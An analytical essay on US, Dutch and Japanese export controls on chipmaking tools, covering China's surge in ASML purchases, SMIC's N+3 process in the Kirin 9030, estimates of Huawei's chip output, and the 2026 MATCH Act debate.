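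In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from the United States. ASML called this "a technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. A year later, the House committee still complained that only certain Chinese buyers faced restrictions on these machines.

The American rules of 2 December 2024 went further. They put new restrictions on 140 companies, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ASML sees business as usual despite US chip export curbs* (2024). They also created a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. It covered equipment made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including by subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch firms, which narrowed the route through Malaysia. ASML (2024) said the December rules took effect at once but gave companies until 31 December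 to comply with some parts.

But the government exempted 33 countries from the new rule, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both had their own country-wide controls on the most advanced tools and some restrictions on particular buyers, but nothing as broad as the American ban on supplying listed companies. Lam now needed a licence to sell to SwaySure, while ASML and Tokyo Electron generally did not if they shipped from their home countries. Van Gerven (2024) observed in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that the Dutch had copied American rules before, so the exemption could have been temporary in practice. SemiAnalysis had argued in October that Washington could restrict exports of nearly all Japanese and Dutch tools by claiming authority over any machine with American content, but warned of the diplomatic damage.

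### What the tools were for

Many observers called the surge stockpiling. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said that Beijing was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". SemiAnalysis made a stronger case for this in October 2023. Spending on tools in China normally rises and falls with spending elsewhere, because chips sell on a world market. But in 2023, four large toolmakers' combined sales in China rose from $3.7 billion in the first quarter to an estimated $8.7 billion in the third, 50% above the previous peak, while most of the industry was still in a downturn.

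ASML had another explanation, which Wennink gave investors in Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He said most of the machines ASML shipped to China in 2023 had been ordered in 2022. Demand had exceeded supply for two years, and Chinese customers had received well under half of what they ordered. ASML could fill those orders once customers elsewhere delayed their purchases. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, gave the same reason for the high sales of 2024, and some of the other toolmakers told the House committee much the same. SemiAnalysis was skeptical of the account, calling it "Convenient to say the least."

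ASML's backlog explanation is convenient, but the industry's figures partly support it. SEMI's data imply that equipment sales outside China fell by about 3 percent in 2024, so ASML probably did have machines to spare. The backlog cannot explain why Chinese firms ordered so much in 2022. It also fits badly with the committee's finding that orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled in 2024, if the committee means new orders and not deliveries. Some of that increase presumably came from buyers who would have preferred a 2050i.

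Companies that bought early because of the rules were not necessarily buying for advanced chips, though. A company that makes 28 nm chips for cars also has reason to stock up if it expects the next rule to cover its machines, and China was building many such factories. In January 2024 TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024) counted 44 in operation and 22 under construction, and forecast that 32 would add capacity at 28 nm or older nodes by the end of the year. It also forecast that China's share of the world's capacity for such chips would grow from 31 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2027. Even SemiAnalysis, a harsh critic of the controls, thought most shipments were for older nodes.

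ASML's sales of dry lithography machines support the same conclusion. China's share of these sales also rose sharply, though less than its share of immersion machine sales. Dry machines cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, and although an advanced factory needs some for its coarser layers, it would hardly need this many. Part of the surge in purchases was also for making memory chips. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers), to receive more than $7 billion of equipment. Some of CXMT's production may well count as advanced, but it does not add to the supply of 7 nm processors.

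The number of machines is perhaps the strongest evidence that the surge does not measure advanced capacity. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and 59 percent of them, or about 247, went to China. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that 15 advanced immersion machines could support a 7 nm plant processing about 30,000 wafers a month, so most of the 247 must have gone to other work. But diverting only about one in sixteen of them would be enough for another plant of that size, provided that the diverted machines were suitable immersion models.

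In October 2024 Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was doing something like this. They wrote that two of its factories are joined by a bridge with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One factory is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import tools that the first cannot. SMIC could break the rules by sending wafers across the bridge without moving any tools, and a supplier who checked would find the tools where they were meant to be. They added that other buyers could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any factory.

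The bridge makes sharing easy, but the claim that SMIC does share is an inference from the layout and from SMIC's obvious motive. A year earlier, Lam's executives had played down the general suspicion that customers misused mature-node tools, saying that the company followed strict guidelines and that misuse was probably much less common than people feared. But a supplier is not well placed to know, and has a reason not to look too closely. The House committee wrote only that Chinese buyers "could be diverting" the NXT:1980i to advanced production.

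The committee's sales data list SMIC units other than the Beijing one among the top Chinese customers of four of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. One of the units named is SMIC South China, apparently the part of the company with the 7 nm lines. If so, at least one foreign toolmaker sold a good deal directly to the advanced plants. The committee does not say which toolmaker it was, what it sold, or whether the sales came before October 2022. Even after that date, a Japanese or Dutch supplier could have made many of these sales legally.

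The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleges none. Each toolmaker told investigators that it had complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The investigators did not test those assurances, so the report does not establish that the companies complied. Its recommendations are mostly about sales that were legal. The committee wanted country-wide controls on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced factories and most 28 nm ones use, and on older immersion machines such as the 1980i.

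## 2025 and 2026: what China's factories produced and how analysts read it

When Huawei launched its Mate 80 phones in late 2025, observers guessed that SMIC had made their new processor, the Kirin 9030, on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. That December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, which is denser than the SMIC 7 nm process it descends from but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

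### The Kirin 9030

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published its own teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which compared the Kirin 9030 with a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process, a refinement of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC now fits about 22 percent more circuitry into the same area than it did with N+2 and would need roughly the same gain again to match TSMC's 5 nm.

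The chip's finest wires run 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. Double patterning with a DUV immersion machine gets down to about 40 nm in practice. To reach 32.5 nm that way, the machine would have to print lines 65 nm apart, which is a half-pitch of 32.5 nm. The resolution formula then gives:

k1 = 32.5 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.23

That is below the physical limit of 0.25 for k1, so double patterning cannot produce these wires. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which need a k1 of 0.27 and 0.28. Both are barely feasible, and Ahmad and Wagner found that both layers are consistent with double patterning.

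SMIC apparently runs the wall-building sequence twice for the finest layer. It can easily print lines 130 nm apart, and the walls from the first round serve as the ridges for the second, so each printed line becomes four. The transistors' fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current, seem to be made the same way, with a printed pitch of 128 nm and a final pitch of 32 nm. The extra round adds masks and leaves less room for overlay errors. Under the microscope, the finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. N6 needs only double patterning, at a pitch of about 40 nm.

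The 32.5 nm pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since speed and power use depend on the whole process. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as leading Android phones did three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, so it overstates how far SMIC's manufacturing lags.

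A teardown examines a working chip, so it cannot measure yield. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 mm², against 107 mm² for the Mate 60 Pro's chip. If defects were as common as Allen's 50 percent yield figure implied in 2023, about 40 percent of the larger chips would work, and a wafer would supply roughly 170 working chips, compared with 275 of the smaller ones. At $10,000 a wafer, each working Kirin 9030 would cost about $59. SMIC has had two years to reduce defects, but N+3 has more steps that can introduce them.

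N+3 arrived when SemiAnalysis had expected a Chinese 5 nm chip, but it falls short of 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 5 nm density with a further process, N+4, still without EUV. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning, and they expect the step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic and says this will match the density of the most advanced foundry processes by 2031. But Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers, and other companies' stacked chips would also look much denser by that measure.

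### How many chips

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity. Allen had expected SMIC's two advanced Shanghai plants to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to nearly reach that level that year, which would put the expansion perhaps a year behind Allen's forecast. The comparison is rough because Allen's figure included some production at 14 nm.

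Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

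These figures are a poor measure of whether the tool controls worked. TSMC, not SMIC, made many of the dies, the pieces of silicon inside the finished chips. According to a March 2025 CSIS paper written at least partly by Allen, Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million TSMC dies. A 910C contains two dies, so that stock could supply up to a million chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms had barely begun to make it. If Huawei runs short of memory, Ascend output falls even when SMIC has made enough processors.

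A rough calculation suggests that phone processors take up more of SMIC's capacity than AI chips do. If 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer and a fifth of them are usable once Huawei has switched off the faulty sections, each wafer supplies enough for eight 910Cs, which use two dies each. Making 600,000 910Cs a year would then take about 6,000 wafers a month. Making 60 million phone processors a year, at 170 working chips per wafer, would take about 29,000 wafers a month.

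Reports in 2026 described Chinese chip designers competing for scarce 7 nm capacity at SMIC. These reports are more direct evidence of a factory bottleneck than any Ascend estimate, but they do not show whether SMIC lacks machines or loses too many chips to defects. Ahmad and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Rules that target SMIC alone will matter less as a result. Beijing may want more capacity than SMIC can provide, or a second producer in case sanctions hit SMIC.

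### Gaps in the rules

Allen still criticises how governments carried out the controls, but he now gives the policy more credit than he did in 2023. In his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) called the implementation flawed but described the equipment controls as the most important that the United States had established. He cited his earlier papers on the implementation, including a November 2024 CSIS paper on how allied controls had affected American and Chinese toolmakers.

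One gap Allen described involves the help that toolmakers' engineers give customers with planning factories, installing equipment and solving production problems. His industry sources told him that before October 2022 this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. American firms are still allowed to help factories that make older chips, and Allen saw "reason to suspect" that some Chinese firms had deceived suppliers to get advice for their advanced lines.

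The House Select Committee's sales data support the wider complaint about gaps in the controls, since most of the sales it criticised were legal. N+3 also supports it, because SMIC made its process denser, and probably expanded its capacity, after all three governments had rules in force. But SMIC already owned many of the machines it needed, and quadruple patterning is an established technique, so stricter rules in 2023 would probably have reduced the number of N+3 wafers more than they delayed the process.

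### Few chips at a high cost

Those who think the controls worked can point to how close Huawei once was to the frontier. In August 2018, with TSMC as its manufacturer, it became the second company to launch a 7 nm phone processor, weeks after Apple. It launched a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia. More than six years later, its best phone chip is made on a process comparable to N6. Allen thinks that with EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers might have been at or near parity with the world's leaders by now, whereas SMIC has been "stuck" at 7 nm for years. N+3, which TechInsights confirmed nine days after the testimony, mostly supports his view, because it is an improved 7 nm process rather than a 5 nm one.

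Chinese executives have complained of shortages as well. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that its problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem. They mainly meant American limits on AI chip sales, but those limits would hurt much less if SMIC could make enough substitutes.

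It is generous to assume that SMIC would have matched TSMC without the controls. Even with EUV machines, SMIC would have had to learn to use them at high yields, which is hard even for experienced chipmakers. High costs also matter less to a buyer with state support or no alternative. Ahmad and Wagner think that Chinese chips could be strategically important without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, networks, security-sensitive work and running trained AI models. The controls look successful as a way to keep advanced chips scarce and expensive, but less so as a way to deny China the chips it needs most.

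### Chinese-made lithography

In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that new restrictions then before Congress would defeat their own purpose by speeding up China's development of competing machines. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports similar views from Chinese commentators. One of them, Xiang Ligang, expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

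ASML and the commentators all have an interest in discouraging new rules, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try a worse Chinese machine, and a ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers who will put up with early faults. Allen agrees that the controls made China keener to replace foreign tools. He dates the change to April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. China's central government later told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. YMTC began trying to replace American suppliers before any significant US control applied to it, because it feared that controls would come.

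Allen replies that wanting to replace foreign tools does not ensure success. China's Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set self-sufficiency targets for chips. In September 2024 the research firm Bernstein found that China would probably beat the plan's targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Bernstein's analysis suggests that progress depended more on how difficult each segment was than on export controls. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them without American export controls pushing it to do so. And the chip controls have deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expertise.

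This shows that China can build its own industry even without controls, but controls could still speed it up. The comparison between segments is also weaker than it looks, because governments tend to restrict the technologies that China finds hardest to copy. Progress in those technologies would be slow even if controls did speed it up.

A July 2026 report that China was making DUV immersion machines is more concrete evidence for the argument, but the reported output was only about five a year. That would equip one 7 nm plant every three years, based on SemiAnalysis' estimate of what such a plant needs and assuming the Chinese machines were as fast and accurate as ASML's. In 2024 ASML sold China almost fifty times as many lithography machines of all kinds. China has made real progress, but at that rate it could not replace ASML soon. We can't tell from the machines whether the controls caused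 this progress, because China was already trying to build them before the controls.

### Tool sales and the MATCH Act

China's purchases of chipmaking tools grew less evenly after 2024. Its imports of Japanese chip equipment fell by 2.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue that year, and ASML expects the share to be about 20 percent in 2026. The share could fall without China buying fewer machines, because demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says Chinese demand remains strong.

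The figures fit Allen's view that the controls changed where companies build advanced factories more than they changed total demand for tools. Dassen had similarly told investors in July 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, wherever factories process them. If Allen is right, ASML can make up for lost sales of advanced tools in China by selling to factories elsewhere. Replacing lost sales of older tools would be harder, because many foreign chipmakers do not want to compete with China's expansion at older nodes.

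The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict more of those sales. Pete Ricketts, who chaired the hearing at which Allen testified, is one of its Senate sponsors. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they did not show progress by then, the Commerce Department would impose controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). That could end the exemption both countries received in December 2024.

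The bill would also cover every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. This would close the gap that lets a company buy tools for an older plant next to an advanced one, and it would apply to Hua Hong before N+3 production there has had much time to grow.

The bill's servicing rules could matter more than its sales limits, because they would affect machines China already owns. DUV machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The group may underestimate how much Chinese engineers have learned. Allen also heard in 2023 that South Korean firms were maintaining American tools in China, so outside help might continue unless the new rules stopped it too.

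Negotiators have since softened this part, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how readily the US government grants permission. The text introduced in Congress already provided for licences to service machines at the listed companies' factories, but with a policy of refusing them.

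The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan analysts estimate that the act could leave ASML's revenue 10 percent below their projections, Pascoe (2026) reports in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. In the analysts' worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines.

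The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders, which it calls "unacceptable between partners". *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official says the White House has answered such complaints by calling the bill Congress's initiative. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December.

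In July lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of 5 December the MATCH Act was not yet law, and congressional leaders hoped to hold the final vote on the defence bill before the year-end recess.
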